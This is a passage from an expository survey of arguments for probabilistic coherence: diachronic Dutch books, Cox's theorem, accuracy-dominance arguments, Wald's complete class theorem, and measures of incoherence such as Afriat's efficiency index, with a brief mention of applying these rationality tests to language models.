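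Christopher Hitchcock proposed asking what the bookmaker has to know. In Talbott's case, the agent would also have to forget her original bets, since they would remind her of what she once believed. The bookmaker therefore needs information that she lacks. But LSQ does not affect the agent's memory, and the bookmaker can exploit her without knowing more than she does.

### Two selves and a married couple

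Christensen concluded that vulnerability to a Dutch book made over time does not show that an agent is irrational. He compared an agent's earlier and later selves to a married couple. Suppose a husband has a credence of 0.6 in rain and his wife has 0.4. A bookmaker can sell the husband a $1 ticket on rain for 60 cents and buy one from the wife for 40 cents. Together they are certain to lose 20 cents, but neither is irrational, because they don't have to agree. Christensen thought a person need not agree with her later self either.

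This explains why the Dutch book for Reflection is unconvincing, but it also undermines Lewis's argument. Briggs objects that a person who makes inferences and plans needs her earlier and later selves to fit together better than two strangers do. The objection is stronger for plans than for predictions. The doctor has adopted a policy that conflicts with her own view of the evidence, while the person who expects to take LSQ only predicts that something will go wrong.

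### Incoherence and self-doubt

Briggs makes this difference precise by distinguishing incoherence from self-doubt. Someone who believes both A and not-A is incoherent, because her beliefs cannot all be true. If she instead believes *that she believes* both, she is self-doubting, and that belief might be true and even supported by good evidence.

To tell whether a Dutch book reveals incoherence or self-doubt, Briggs keeps fixed the bets that the agent's actual credences support and considers how they would turn out in other possible situations, including ones where her credences are different. The book reveals incoherence only if the bets lose in all of them. Suppose the agent in the LSQ case never takes the drug, so she makes only the first two trades. In a possible situation where she takes the drug and cannot fly, those two trades earn her 1 + 49 = 50 cents, so the book reveals self-doubt.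 If she does take the drug, she also makes the third trade and her bets lose in every situation, but by then she has actually failed to conditionalize.

The doctor's bets fail the test because Briggs assumes that the doctor cannot mistake her evidence. After a positive result, only situations with a positive result count, and her three trades lose in all of them. The contrast between the two books therefore depends on holding fixed what an agent learns but not what she later believes. Anna Mahtani, in *Diachronic Dutch book arguments*, objects that the test sets the standard for coherence too high and misclassifies some cases of self-doubt. She gives her own account in *Dutch Books, Coherence, and Logical Consistency* (2014), where she rejects the Dutch book for Reflection but leaves the status of Lewis's open.

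Briggs keeps a qualified form of Reflection that applies to agents who are certain they will conditionalize on true evidence. Other agents should adjust for the errors they expect. In the magician's case, the agent expects her certainty to exceed what the evidence supports by 0.05, so her credence in heads given that certainty should be 1 − 0.05 = 0.95. Even the qualified form needs a limit on the number of possible pieces of evidence, because the failures of conglomerability described earlier can make a conditionalizer violate Reflection.

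Rescorla (2022), in *Reflecting on diachronic Dutch books*, denies that the Dutch book for Reflection guarantees a loss, because the bookmaker has to know the agent's later credence. If she takes LSQ and he wrongly thinks it has not worked, he will not offer the third trade, and she will gain 50 cents unless she can fly. Nobody has infallible access to other people's credences. The agent may not know her own either, like a defence lawyer who thinks his client is guilty but convinces himself that he doesn't think so. Once we allow such mistakes, Rescorla argues, an agent who conditionalizes and obeys the probability axioms faces no sure loss from violating Reflection, whereas an agent who follows a different updating rule still faces one. He does not claim that this is enough to justify conditionalization. Van Fraassen's 1995 paper on Reflection answers cases like that of Ulysses and gives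 a new argument that does not rely on Dutch books.

### The largest sure loss

A bookmaker can increase the loss in any of these books by raising the stakes, so the size of the loss means little without a limit on what the agent can bet. Reason, Shirvaikar and colleagues (2026) set a limit and calculate the worst-case loss in *Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models*. They study models that make a forecast, receive data and update. Many machine-learning models do not update by exact conditionalization, so a model's current forecast can differ from the average of its possible later forecasts, weighted by the probabilities it gives to the data. Let D be the total variation distance between the current forecast and this average, which is the largest difference between the probabilities the two assign to the same event.

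Suppose an agent with $110 trades at a model's prices. The model now gives rain a probability of 0.6, but its later forecasts average 0.5, so D = 0.1. The bookmaker proceeds as follows:

1. He sells her 100 tickets that each pay $1 if it rains, for $60.
2. He pays her $50 for a promise to give him, once the data arrive, whatever the 100 tickets are then worth at the model's new price.
3. When the data arrive, he buys the tickets at that price, and she keeps her promise by handing the money back.

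She ends up with $100, whatever the data and the weather. The protocol requires her to always have enough money, not counting the tickets she holds, to cover the largest possible payments on what she has sold. Her promise could cost her up to $100, and she has exactly $100 after the first two trades, so the bookmaker cannot raise the stakes. She loses $10 of her initial $110, or about 9%.

In general, the largest sure loss is D/(1 + D) of the agent's wealth. To see why no book takes more, let L be the fraction she is certain to lose. L is at most D times the spread between the best and worst payoffs of the forecast contracts she trades before the data arrive. The rule about covering debts limits that spread to 1 − L. So L ≤ D(1 − L), which gives L ≤ D/(1 + D).

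The bound doesn't measure the accuracy of either forecast. It also covers only contracts on the forecast quantity and on the data separately, which excludes Lewis's conditional bet. The doctor's credence in an infection is 0.5 before the test, 0.6 given a positive result and 0.4 given a negative one. If she planned to stay at 0.5 whatever the result, her present credence would equal the average of her later ones, so D would be zero, but Lewis's bookmaker could still take 5 cents from her. A model with D = 0 therefore avoids a sure loss on the contracts the bound covers, but it may still fail to conditionalize.

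## Arguments without bets: Cox, accuracy and complete classes

Every Dutch book argument needs a premise that connects an agent's beliefs with the bets she would accept. In 1946 the physicist Richard Cox tried to derive the laws of probability without such a premise, using two assumptions about how degrees of belief depend on one another.

### Cox's functional equation

Write b(A | C) for the plausibility of A given C, which Cox took to be a real number on some scale. He assumed that there are functions S and F such that

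b(not-A | C) = S(b(A | C)),

b(A and B | C) = F(b(B | A and C), b(A | C)).

Under the second assumption, for instance, the plausibility that a horse will enter a race and win it depends only on the plausibility that it will enter and the plausibility that it will win if it enters. For ordinary probabilities, S(x) = 1 − x and F(x, y) = xy.

Let z be the plausibility that the horse enters, y the plausibility that it finishes if it enters, and x the plausibility that it wins if it finishes. We can calculate the plausibility that it does all three in two ways. If we first combine entering with finishing, we get F(x, F(y, z)). If we first combine finishing with winning, we get F(F(x, y), z). So F must be associative:

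F(x, F(y, z)) = F(F(x, y), z).

Cox proved that for any sufficiently smooth and increasing solution, there is a function f such that the product rule holds if we replace every plausibility with its value under f. Similar reasoning about S shows that the new values for A and not-A, each raised to some fixed power m, add up to 1. Raising all the values to that power gives numbers that obey both the product rule and the sum rule.

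This conclusion is weaker than probabilism, because it requires only that some rescaling of the agent's beliefs obey the laws of probability. Suppose her degrees of belief are the squares of probabilities, such as 0.5625 in rain and 0.0625 in no rain. She satisfies Cox's assumptions, with S(x) = (1 − √x)², and taking square roots gives 0.75 and 0.25. The theorem therefore doesn't help against the rival belief functions that Zynda and his critics discuss, unless these are different notations for the same beliefs.

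### Halpern's twelve possibilities

Calculating a plausibility in two ways proves the associativity equation only for values of x, y and z that occur together in the agent's beliefs. *A Counterexample to Theorems of Cox and Fine* (Halpern 2011, first published in 1999) shows that this restriction matters when there are only finitely many possibilities. Halpern divides twelve possibilities into four groups of three and gives each possibility a weight. The plausibility of a claim is its share of the weight, with one small exception.

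| Weights in the group | First, given the first two | First two, given all three | First, given all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 2, 6 | 3/5 | 5/11 | 3/11 |
| 5, 6, 8 | 5/11 | 11/19 | 5/19 |
| 3, 8, 8 | 3/11 | 11/19 | 3/19 |
| 3, 2, 14 | 3/5 | 5/19 | (3 − δ)/19 |

Halpern multiplies the weights in the later groups by huge factors to keep the groups from interfering with each other. He also moves a tiny part δ of the weight of the last group's first member to its second, but only when all three members of that group are possible.

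In each row, F applied to the first two fractions must give the third. Given the first two rows, F is associative for 3/5, 5/11 and 11/19 only if F(3/5, 5/19) equals F(3/11, 11/19). But the last two rows give (3 − δ)/19 for the first and 3/19 for the second, so associativity fails. Rescaling the plausibilities can't make the product rule hold, because both numbers would then have to equal the product of the new values for 3/5, 5/11 and 11/19, and two different plausibilities would get the same value.

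Halpern proves that some infinitely differentiable F fits this example. The example also satisfies S(x) = 1 − x and the ordinary sum rule. It matters less in practice, because its numbers differ from genuine probabilities by at most δ, which can be as small as we like. Halpern conjectures that everything satisfying Cox's assumptions is close, in some sense, to a rescaled probability function.

### Repairing the theorem

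Jeff Paris gave a rigorous proof in 1994 by adding a density assumption. For any three numbers between 0 and 1, some chain of nested events must have successive conditional plausibilities as close to those numbers as we like. If F is continuous, associativity then holds for all numbers. The assumption requires infinitely many events. We could supply them with coin tosses, as for Savage's P6, but the agent would then need beliefs about events she had never considered. In *Cox's Theorem Revisited*, Halpern also proves a version in which the same F and S apply across infinitely many finite sets of possibilities. None of these versions covers someone with only ten degrees of belief.

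We could instead assume that F is associative for all numbers. Halpern had accused Cox of overlooking the need for this, but after Paul Snow pointed out that Cox made the assumption explicitly in 1946, Halpern conceded the point in his later paper. In an online posting, *counterexample to cox* (1999), Snow welcomed Halpern's acknowledgement that he had not refuted a theorem of Cox's. *The Cox Theorem* nevertheless calls the step a logical mistake. Halpern thinks the explicit assumption makes the theorem no more attractive, because it constrains F even for numbers that are never anyone's degree of belief. A finite version also needs an equation for S that he finds hard to call natural. *Cox's Theorem and the Jaynesian Interpretation of Probability* (2015) adds a separate axiom to exclude examples like Halpern's.

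A more basic objection is that Cox assumes a single number describes each belief, which Halpern calls a strong assumption. Any two real numbers can be compared, so the theorem does not apply to an agent who finds two claims incomparable in plausibility, or whose credence that a new drug works is the whole range from 0.2 to 0.8.

Even a single number can violate Cox's first assumption if it measures the strength of an agent's evidence. In Ellsberg's urn, 30 of the 90 balls are red and the rest are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. An agent draws one ball, and we measure her support for a claim about its color by the lowest chance compatible with what she knows. "Black" and "blue" both get 0, because there may be no black balls and there are certainly no blue ones. But "not black" gets 1/3, because the 30 red balls may be the only ones that aren't black, and "not blue" gets 1. The number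 for a claim therefore does not determine the number for its negation. A defender of Cox can reply that this number measures evidence and not belief, but would then have to explain why belief must work differently.

### Closeness to the truth

Accuracy arguments also assume that credences are numerical. They defend the laws of probability on the grounds that credences should be close to the truth. Joyce put forward the best-known version in 1998. The usual measure of distance from the truth is the Brier score, the squared error introduced earlier. Credences of 0.6 in both H and not-H score 0.52 whichever is true, while credences of 0.5 in both score 0.50.

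The score is a squared distance, so the geometry of de Finetti's Dutch book proof also explains this result. The coherent credences lie on the line between the two possible truths, and the nearest point on it to (0.6, 0.6) is (0.5, 0.5), at a squared distance of 0.02. The segment joining these two points meets the line at a right angle. By Pythagoras's theorem, the squared distance from (0.6, 0.6) to either truth is therefore 0.52, which is 0.02 more than the 0.50 from (0.5, 0.5).

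Predd, Osherson and colleagues (2007) give an example with three possible states in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules*. A forecaster has a credence of 0.95 in one event and only 0.55 in another that must occur if the first does. Suppose the events are heavy snow and snow of any kind. The coherent pairs now form a triangle with corners at (1, 1), (0, 1) and (0, 0), and the point in it nearest to the forecaster's pair is (0.75, 0.75).

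| Credences in heavy snow and in snow | Heavy snow | Light snow | No snow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 and 0.55 | 0.205 | 1.105 | 1.205 |
| 0.75 and 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.625 | 1.125 |

The improvement is 0.08 where the angle is a right angle and 0.48 for light snow, where the angle is obtuse. The same proof works for any finite list of propositions. The coherent credences are the weighted averages of the possible truths, so they form a convex set. If we move from a point outside such a set to the nearest point in it, we get closer to every point in the set, including every possible truth.

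### Why squared error?

Measuring error by absolute instead of squared differences can reverse the result. Suppose exactly one of three runners will win a race. Credences of 1/3 in each have a total error of 2/3 + 1/3 + 1/3 = 4/3, whoever wins. Credences of 0 in each are incoherent, but their total error is always 1.

Squared error is strictly proper, so anyone with coherent credences expects them to score better than any others. With a credence of 0.6, she expects a penalty of 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24. Reporting 0.65 instead would raise the expected penalty to 0.2425. Under absolute error, however, she would expect a penalty of 0.48 from reporting 0.6 and 0.47 from reporting 0.65, so she would have a reason to exaggerate.

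Predd and colleagues prove that the dominance result holds for every continuous, strictly proper score that sums over a finite list of propositions. For any incoherent set of credences, some coherent set scores better in every state. No other set scores at least as well as a coherent set in every state, because its expected score, calculated with the coherent credences, would then be at least as good as theirs, which strict propriety rules out.

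For the first part, they replace squared distance with a quantity called a Bregman divergence, d(y, x). For a single proposition, it is the extra penalty that someone with credence y expects from reporting x. For squared error it is (y − x)², which in the example above is 0.05² = 0.0025. If g is the nearest coherent point to an incoherent point f, then every possible truth v satisfies

d(v, f) ≥ d(v, g) + d(g, f),

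which takes the place of Pythagoras's theorem. *On Accuracy and Coherence with Infinite Opinion Sets* (2020) extends the dominance results to infinitely many propositions.

The argument for probabilism therefore depends on the case for strict propriety. Joyce argued in 2009 that for any coherent credences there could be evidence to which they are the only rational response. If an agent with those credences expected some others to be at least as accurate, she could rationally switch, so her own would not be the only rational response. The premise is plausible, since she could learn that the objective chances match her credences. But it is already a judgment about which credences are rational, and such judgments were supposed to follow from considerations of accuracy. Hájek has criticized Joyce's argument, and Richard Pettigrew has defended it.

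Other disputes concern what a score should reward. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011) describes an example from Graham Oddie about the flag of Suriname, which has one star. One person is certain that it has two stars, while another divides her credence equally between two and three. Oddie thinks the first is closer to the truth, but her Brier score is worse (2, compared with 1.5). Ben Levinstein objects that some questions matter more in some states than in others, as when someone's well-being becomes important to you only if you meet and fall in love. If the weights vary in this way, the score is no longer strictly proper and the dominance argument fails.

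An agent who accepts several scores may also have no clear way to improve her incoherent credences. Aaron Bronfman pointed out that different replacements can be better by different scores, and that each replacement may risk a very bad result by another score. She might then be permitted to keep the credences she has.

### Is accuracy all that matters?

Kenny Easwaran and Branden Fitelson describe an agent who knows that a trick coin has a 0.7 chance of landing heads. Her credences are 0.7 in heads and 0.6 in tails. The coherent pairs that are more accurate than hers however the coin lands give heads a credence between about 0.53 and 0.57, so none of them matches her evidence. The sensible correction, 0.7 and 0.3, is less accurate than her original credences if the coin lands tails, with a penalty of 0.98 instead of 0.65.

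Her original credences are still a poor choice given the known chances, because their expected score is 0.51, compared with 0.42 for the sensible correction. Pettigrew uses such comparisons to argue that accuracy can also justify matching credences to chances. But his argument needs the premise that an agent should reject an option if another has a better expected score under every possible chance function, and accuracy does not explain why chance should have this authority. Meacham also questions whether accuracy alone can justify norms about evidence.

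A second difficulty arises when credences affect the facts. Suppose a mind-reader controls whether X is true. If an agent's credences in X and not-X are exactly 0.8 and 0.1, he makes X true and she scores 0.05. Otherwise he makes X false if her credence in X is above 0.5 and true if it is not, so she scores at least 0.25. Credences of 0.85 and 0.15 would score lower than the incoherent pair whether X were true or false. But if she adopted them, he would make X false and she would score 1.445.

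Savage's theory has the same trouble with the smoker, whose choice affects how long she lives. Joyce and Pettigrew accept that the argument for probabilism fails in such cases. Jason Konek and Levinstein reply that credences should fit the world, not change it, so dominance still applies. That reply fits the ordinary idea of belief better, but it means an agent should sometimes prefer credences she knows will be less accurate.

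An agent could also lower her total score by having fewer opinions. With credences of 0.5 in X and not-X she scores 0.50, but with no opinion about not-X she scores 0.25. Averaging the scores removes that incentive, but she could then get a perfect average by believing only a tautology. Jennifer Carr began the study of comparisons between sets of beliefs about different propositions. The dominance theorem avoids these comparisons by fixing the list of propositions in advance, so people who want accurate beliefs need some further reason to have beliefs about anything interesting.

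### Accuracy and learning

In 2006 Hilary Greaves and David Wallace gave an accuracy argument for conditionalization. It assumes that an agent has coherent credences and that her evidence will be exactly one of a list of mutually exclusive propositions. Under any strictly proper score, the plans she expects to do best are those that conditionalize.

The doctor from Lewis's Dutch book has a credence of 0.6 in an infection given a positive test, but plans to adopt 0.5 if the test is positive. By her present credences, after a positive result 0.5 has an expected score of 0.25 and 0.6 has an expected score of 0.24. Lower scores are better, so she expects her plan to do worse than conditionalizing. Peter Brown had already proved in 1976 that planning to conditionalize also maximizes the expected utility of later choices.

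But a plan with a worse expected score may still turn out better. Pettigrew and Briggs (2018), in *An Accuracy-Dominance Argument for Conditionalization*, therefore look for plans that lose accuracy in every state. They add the score of an agent's present credences to the score of the credences she will adopt. Suppose we count only three of the doctor's credences: 0.3 that the test will be positive and the patient infected, 0.2 that it will be positive and the patient not infected, and the 0.5 she plans to assign to infection after a positive result. A rival set of credences, in the same order, is 0.275, 0.225 and 0.55.

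| State | Doctor's total | Rival's total |
|---|---|---|
| Positive and infected | 0.78 | 0.77875 |
| Positive and not infected | 0.98 | 0.97875 |
| Negative | 0.13 | 0.12625 |

The rival conditionalizes, since 0.275/0.5 = 0.55, and does better in every state. The doctor effectively has two opinions about the chance of infection after a positive test, 0.6 now and 0.5 later, and the rival uses their average, 0.55, for both.

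Nielsen (2021), in *Accuracy-Dominance and Conditionalization*, found a mistake in the general theorem. Pettigrew and Briggs had claimed that if an agent has coherent credences and plans to conditionalize, no alternative does at least as well in every state and better in some. But their definition of conditionalizing doesn't limit how she plans to respond to evidence she is certain she won't receive. Someone certain that a test will be positive could plan to respond to a negative result by becoming certain that it was positive. Planning to believe the actual result would do better if the test were negative and no worse otherwise. Nielsen repairs the argument by requiring the agent to become certain of whatever she learns. He proves that any plan that violates conditionalization has a conditionalizing alternative that does better in every state and is not itself dominated.

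The argument also requires that we sum accuracy across times, perhaps with different weights. A sceptic can say that only accuracy at each moment matters. Even if we accept the sum, the result does not require an agent to keep to her earlier opinions. Pettigrew and Briggs compare an agent who abandons them to someone who buys cinema tickets in the morning and sells them at a small loss in the afternoon. She would have more money if she had done neither, but she may have changed her mind about going. So, like Lewis's Dutch book, the argument is strongest against plans.

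### Decision rules and the risk set

Wald's complete class theorem is about choices rather than credences. A decision rule specifies what to do for each possible result of an observation. Its risk in a given state is its average loss in that state. A rule is admissible if no other rule has equal or lower risk in every state and strictly lower risk in at least one.

Suppose a doctor must decide whether to treat a patient for an infection, using a test that is right 80% of the time whether or not the patient is infected. Leaving an infection untreated carries a loss of 10, treating a healthy patient carries a loss of 5, and the right decision carries no loss.

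| Rule | Risk if infected | Risk if healthy |
|---|---|---|
| Always treat | 0 | 5 |
| Follow the test | 0.2 × 10 = 2 | 0.2 × 5 = 1 |
| Never treat | 10 | 0 |
| Do the opposite of the test | 0.8 × 10 = 8 | 0.8 × 5 = 4 |

Each rule is a point on a graph, with its risk if the patient is infected on the horizontal axis and its risk if he is healthy on the vertical one. The doctor can reach any point between the rules by choosing among them at random, so the risk set is a parallelogram with the four rules at its corners. Doing the opposite of the test is inadmissible. The admissible rules lie on the two lower-left edges, which run from "always treat" through "follow the test" to "never treat".

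Now take any admissible rule. Any rule that dominated it would be in the quarter of the graph below it and to its left, so apart from the rule itself this region contains no point of the risk set. Since both regions are convex, we can draw a straight line through the rule's point that separates them. The line cannot slope upwards, because it would then cut through the lower-left region. Its equation is therefore

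p × (risk if infected) + (1 − p) × (risk if healthy) = constant,

for some p from 0 to 1. All the other rules are on the line or above it. So if p is the probability of infection, no rule has a lower expected loss than this one. A rule with this property is called a Bayes rule for the prior p. With more states, a plane or its higher-dimensional counterpart replaces the line. *Aggregation of Pareto optimal models* (2021) uses a similar geometric argument to introduce the theorem.

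Following the test has an expected loss of 1 + p, compared with 5(1 − p) for always treating and 10p for never treating. Following the test is therefore a Bayes rule for every prior p between 1/9 and 2/3.

Conversely, a Bayes rule is admissible if its prior gives every state a positive probability, since any rule that dominated it would have a lower expected loss. But *Bayes with No Shame* (2026) notes that an admissible rule's prior may give some states zero probability. With such a prior, a Bayes rule can be inadmissible. For example, a doctor who is certain that a patient is healthy has no reason to avoid a mistake that would harm the patient only if the patient were infected.

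### Infinitely many states

With infinitely many states, some admissible rules are not Bayes rules for any prior. Suppose someone measures an unknown quantity once, with a normally distributed error of variance 1, and her loss is the squared error of her estimate. If she reports the measurement itself, her risk is 1 whatever the true value is, and this rule is admissible. But if her prior is normal with mean 0 and variance t, she minimises her expected loss by multiplying the measurement by t/(t + 1), which makes that loss t/(t + 1). Reporting the measurement is worse by 1/(t + 1), which approaches zero as t grows but never reaches it.

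Wald called such rules "Bayes in the wide sense". According to *On Extended Admissible Procedures and their Nonstandard Bayes Risk* (2016), they can form an essentially complete class in cases where ordinary Bayes rules do not. A class is essentially complete if, for every rule, it contains one whose risk is no higher in any state. *Towards Machine Wald* (2015) describes how Lucien Le Cam later removed several of Wald's conditions.

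However, a rule can be a limit of Bayes rules without being admissible. Suppose she measures ten unrelated quantities in this way, and her loss is the sum of the ten squared errors. Reporting all the measurements has a risk of 10. In 1956 Charles Stein proved that this rule is inadmissible whenever there are at least three quantities. With Willard James he later found a simple rule that beats it, which multiplies every measurement by

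1 − (k − 2)/(sum of the squared measurements),

where k is the number of quantities. With ten quantities, the risk is 2 if the true values are all zero. The advantage shrinks as the true values move away from zero but never disappears.

Stein's result seems strange because the quantities can be unrelated, such as the weight of a parcel, the height of a hill and the price of tea. It makes sense to combine their measurements because the loss function counts only the total error. The James–Stein rule can increase the expected error for one of the quantities, so someone who cared only about the parcel might do better to report its measured weight.

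In other infinite problems, admissibility is useless as a guide. *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification* (2023) considers a policy maker whose data would not settle the effect of a treatment even if the sample were unlimited. In the problems it covers, every decision rule is admissible. *Universal time-series forecasting with mixture predictors* (2020) finds that in a long-run forecasting problem, no forecaster is admissible unless one has zero long-run loss on every process under consideration. If a forecaster has positive long-run loss on some process, we can average its probabilities with those of that process. The mixture has zero long-run loss on that process and does no worse than the original forecaster on any other. In that case, anyone who treats avoiding dominated options as an absolute requirement would have to reject every forecaster.

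### A prior that nobody believes

Wald's theorem, which some arguments about AI risk cite, does not show that a doctor who follows the test has a credence in infection. She may just be following the hospital's instructions. The prior comes from the slope of the separating line, and any value between 1/9 and 2/3 fits her rule.

It also depends on the losses. If we double both risks in the infected state, the same rules remain admissible, but following the test now fits priors between 1/17 and 1/2. Only the product of probability and loss affects the choice, so the theorem faces the same problem of state-dependent utility that Savage does. The theorem also assumes that the doctor cares about her average loss within each state, and someone with Allais's preferences could object to that before any question about priors arises.

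The theorem is more informative about combinations of decisions. Suppose the doctor also has to decide whether to isolate the patient, with the same losses as before for each kind of mistake, and that she always treats and never isolates. Each rule is admissible on its own, but the first requires a prior of at least 2/3 and the second a prior of at most 1/9. Her total risks are 10 if he is infected and 5 if he is healthy. Following the test in both decisions would reduce them to 4 and 2. If her total loss is the sum of the losses from the two decisions, she has to choose as if she had a single prior for both to avoid such combinations.

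## Measuring incoherence and exploiting present bias

Real people often fall short of the standards that these theorems set, but most of the results so far only separate coherent agents from incoherent ones. Someone whose credences in rain and no rain add up to 1.01 is classed with someone whose credences add up to 1.9. The obvious measure of how incoherent each person is would be how much a bookmaker can be sure of taking from them, but that amount depends on the stakes, so we first have to choose a unit.

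### Loss per dollar staked

In *Two Measures of Incoherence*, Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (1998) count what each side puts up in a bet. When an agent pays 60 cents for a $1 ticket, she puts up 60 cents and the bookmaker puts up the other 40. Her rate of loss is her guaranteed loss divided by the total she puts up across all the bets, and the bookmaker's rate of profit is that same loss divided by the total he puts up. The bookmaker chooses the bets that maximize whichever rate is being measured.

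Suppose exactly one of three runners will win a race. Ann's credences that each will win are 0.6, 0.7 and 0.2, while Beth's are 0.5 each. Both sets add up to 1.5, so either woman would pay $1.50 for three tickets, one on each runner, that together return $1. She would lose a third of her stake, and no other bets give a higher guaranteed rate of loss.

The bookmaker's rate of profit is higher with Ann, because he can ignore the third runner. He sells her tickets on the first two for $1.30 and pays out at most $1. He has to put up only 40 + 30 = 70 cents, so his rate is 30/70, or about 43%. With Beth he has to sell all three tickets, which earns him 50 cents on $1.50. These credences and rates of profit come from Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (1999), in *How Sets of Coherent Probabilities May Serve as Models for Degrees of Incoherence*. If we raise Beth's credences slightly, the two measures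 rank the women in opposite orders:

| Credences | Rate of loss | Rate of profit |
|---|---|---|
| Ann: 0.6, 0.7, 0.2 | 33% | 43% |
| Beth: 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 33% | 33% |
| Beth: 0.52, 0.52, 0.52 | 36% | 39% |

The ranking changes because a bookmaker needs little of his own money to sell an expensive ticket, so Ann's two high credences are cheap to exploit.

### Distance from coherence

Julia Staffel proposed a different unit in 2019. She caps each ticket at $1 and measures the largest total loss that a book can guarantee. De Bona and Staffel (2021), in *Updating Incoherent Credences*, explain that this loss equals the smallest total change that would make the agent's credences coherent. The loss can't be larger because, judged by the nearest coherent credences, the agent misprices each $1 ticket only by the change in that credence. Her expected loss is therefore at most the total change, and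 a guaranteed loss can't exceed an expected one. Ann and Beth are each 0.5 away from coherence.

This measure adds up separate faults, which a rate of loss does not. Someone with a credence of 0.6 in both rain and no rain is 0.2 away from coherence. Someone with credences of 0.57 in both answers to each of three unrelated questions is 0.42 away. But per dollar of the tickets' face value, the first person loses 10 cents and the second only 7, because the extra tickets increase the total stake as well as the loss. The bound that Reason and colleagues proved for forecasts uses another unit, the agent's wealth.

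A measure of incoherence can also guide people who are already incoherent, whereas conditionalization as usually defined applies only to coherent credences. In a medical version of De Bona and Staffel's example, Jane and Clara both have credences of 0.4 that a patient is infected and will test positive, 0.4 that he is not infected and will test positive, 0.9 that he will test positive, and 0.1 that he will test negative. The first two should add up to the third, so both women are 0.1 away from coherence. If the test is positive, Jane plans to have a credence of 0.5 that he is infected, and Clara plans to have a credence of 0.3.

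Jane's plan adds nothing to her possible loss of 10 cents. Raising the first two credences to 0.45 would make her coherent, and 0.5 would then be the right credence after a positive test. Clara can lose more:

1. She pays 40 cents for a $1 ticket on "positive and infected".
2. She pays 3 cents for a ticket that pays 30 cents if the test is negative.
3. If the test is positive, she sells the first ticket for 30 cents.

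She loses 13 cents whatever the result. De Bona and Staffel recommend plans that, like Jane's, do not increase the possible sure loss. For a coherent agent, following this recommendation amounts to conditionalizing.

However, Konek points out in *Degrees of Incoherence, Dutch Bookability & Guidance Value* that reducing an agent's possible sure loss doesn't always improve the agent's decisions. Joshua knows that a coin has a 0.2 chance of landing heads, but has a credence of 0.2 in both heads and tails. He can choose between an option worth 3 on heads and 4 on tails and another worth −1 on heads and 6 on tails. If he uses his credence in heads, he takes the second, which has an expected value of 4.6 given the known chance. The nearest coherent credences are 0.5 and 0.5. If he moved to them, no bookmaker could guarantee him a loss, but he would take the first option, which has an expected value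 of only 3.8. Moving to 0.2 and 0.8 would protect him equally well, and he would still take the second option. Konek therefore suggests scoring credences by how well they guide decisions.

### Afriat's theorem and the efficiency index

Economists measure incoherence in choices using records of what people buy. Purchase x is directly revealed preferred to purchase y if y would have cost no more than x when the consumer bought x. A chain of such comparisons from x to y also makes x revealed preferred to y. The generalized axiom of revealed preference, or GARP, requires that if x is revealed preferred to y, then x would not have cost less than y when the consumer bought y.

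Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that a finite record satisfies GARP if and only if some continuous, increasing and concave utility function makes every purchase the best that the consumer could afford with what she spent. The harder half of the proof shows that GARP lets us assign each purchase xₜ a number uₜ and a positive weight λₜ such that, for every pair of purchases,

uₛ ≤ uₜ + λₜ × (cost of xₛ − cost of xₜ, both at the prices of purchase t).

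Then let U(x) be the right-hand side with x in place of xₛ, minimized over all t. The inequalities imply that U(xₜ) = uₜ. Any x that cost no more than xₜ at the prices when xₜ was chosen has U(x) ≤ uₜ, so xₜ maximizes U within its budget.

Lanier, Polisson and Quah (2024), in *Money Pumps and Bounded Rationality*, give a simple violation. Suppose a shopper buys one apple and two pears when apples cost $1 and pears $2, and two apples and one pear when the prices are reversed. She spends $5 each time, although the other basket would have cost $4. A trader who sold her each basket and bought the other at the same prices would make $1 on each purchase and have no fruit left over after both.

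Afriat's efficiency index is the largest fraction we can multiply every budget by so that no violation remains. For this shopper it is 4/5. *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations* (Echenique, Lee and Shum, 2011) defines the money pump index as the trader's profit divided by the shopper's spending. Here it is 2/10.

The two indices can disagree badly. In one of Echenique and colleagues' examples, with suitable numbers, a consumer makes three purchases:

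| Purchase | What she paid | What the alternative would have cost |
|---|---|---|
| First | 10 cents | 10 cents (the second) |
| Second | 10 cents | 10 cents (the third) |
| Third | $1 | 1 cent (the first) |

Any cut to her budgets, however small, breaks the two ties and removes the cycle. Her efficiency index is therefore 1, the same as for a perfectly consistent consumer, even though the pump takes 99 cents of her $1.20.

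A consumer can suffer a net loss to a trader and still have a consistent ranking of baskets. Lanier and colleagues describe someone who buys one unit of each of two goods at $1 apiece, and two units of each in the festive season at $2 apiece. A trader who swaps the baskets loses $2 in the first round and gains $4 in the second. Yet the consumer's purchases satisfy GARP, which rules out only pumps in which the trader doesn't lose money in any round.

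### What shoppers lose

Echenique and colleagues applied their index to the food purchases of 494 households at four grocery stores in a large Midwestern city. The data came from checkout scanners and covered 104 weeks from June 1991. They grouped the purchases into 26 four-week periods and searched for cycles of two, three or four purchases. They found violations in 396 households, but a typical violation would have cost only about 6% of food spending, or $12.80 out of a monthly average of $213. Poorer, older, smaller and less educated households had higher indices.

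Some of these violations may not be real, because the researchers used shelf prices and some shoppers paid less with coupons. When they allowed for pricing errors as large as the typical variation in coupon discounts, they could not reject the hypothesis of consistency for any household. But their test tends to miss real violations. When they simulated households that divided their budgets at random, on average only three or four out of 494 violated GARP, so passing the test is little evidence that a household is rational.

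Tests similar to GARP can check for expected utility, which GARP itself does not. Suppose that an agent can buy rain tickets, which pay $1 if it rains, and dry tickets, which pay $1 if it doesn't. She buys more rain tickets than dry ones when rain tickets cost 60 cents and dry tickets cost 40, but more dry tickets when both cost 50 cents. If she maximizes expected utility and is not risk-seeking, the first choice requires a credence in rain of at least 0.6 and the second a credence of at most 0.5. Federico Echenique, Taisuke Imai and Kota Saito measure such failures by how much an agent's beliefs would have to vary between choices to explain them. In this example, her odds on rain would have to change by a factor of 1.5, from 3:2 to 1:1.

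Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, proposes using such tests on language models, applying de Finetti's theorem to their stated probabilities, Afriat's to their purchases, and a theorem of Echenique and Saito to their choices under uncertainty. Humans don't need to supply correct answers for the tests, so developers could generate many problems and penalize inconsistency in training. In a 2023 experiment that Andrews cites, GPT-3.5 had an average efficiency index above 0.997, higher than that of people in comparable tests, but the problems involved only two goods. Andrews stresses that a model could pass every test and still have a terrible utility function.

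### Present bias

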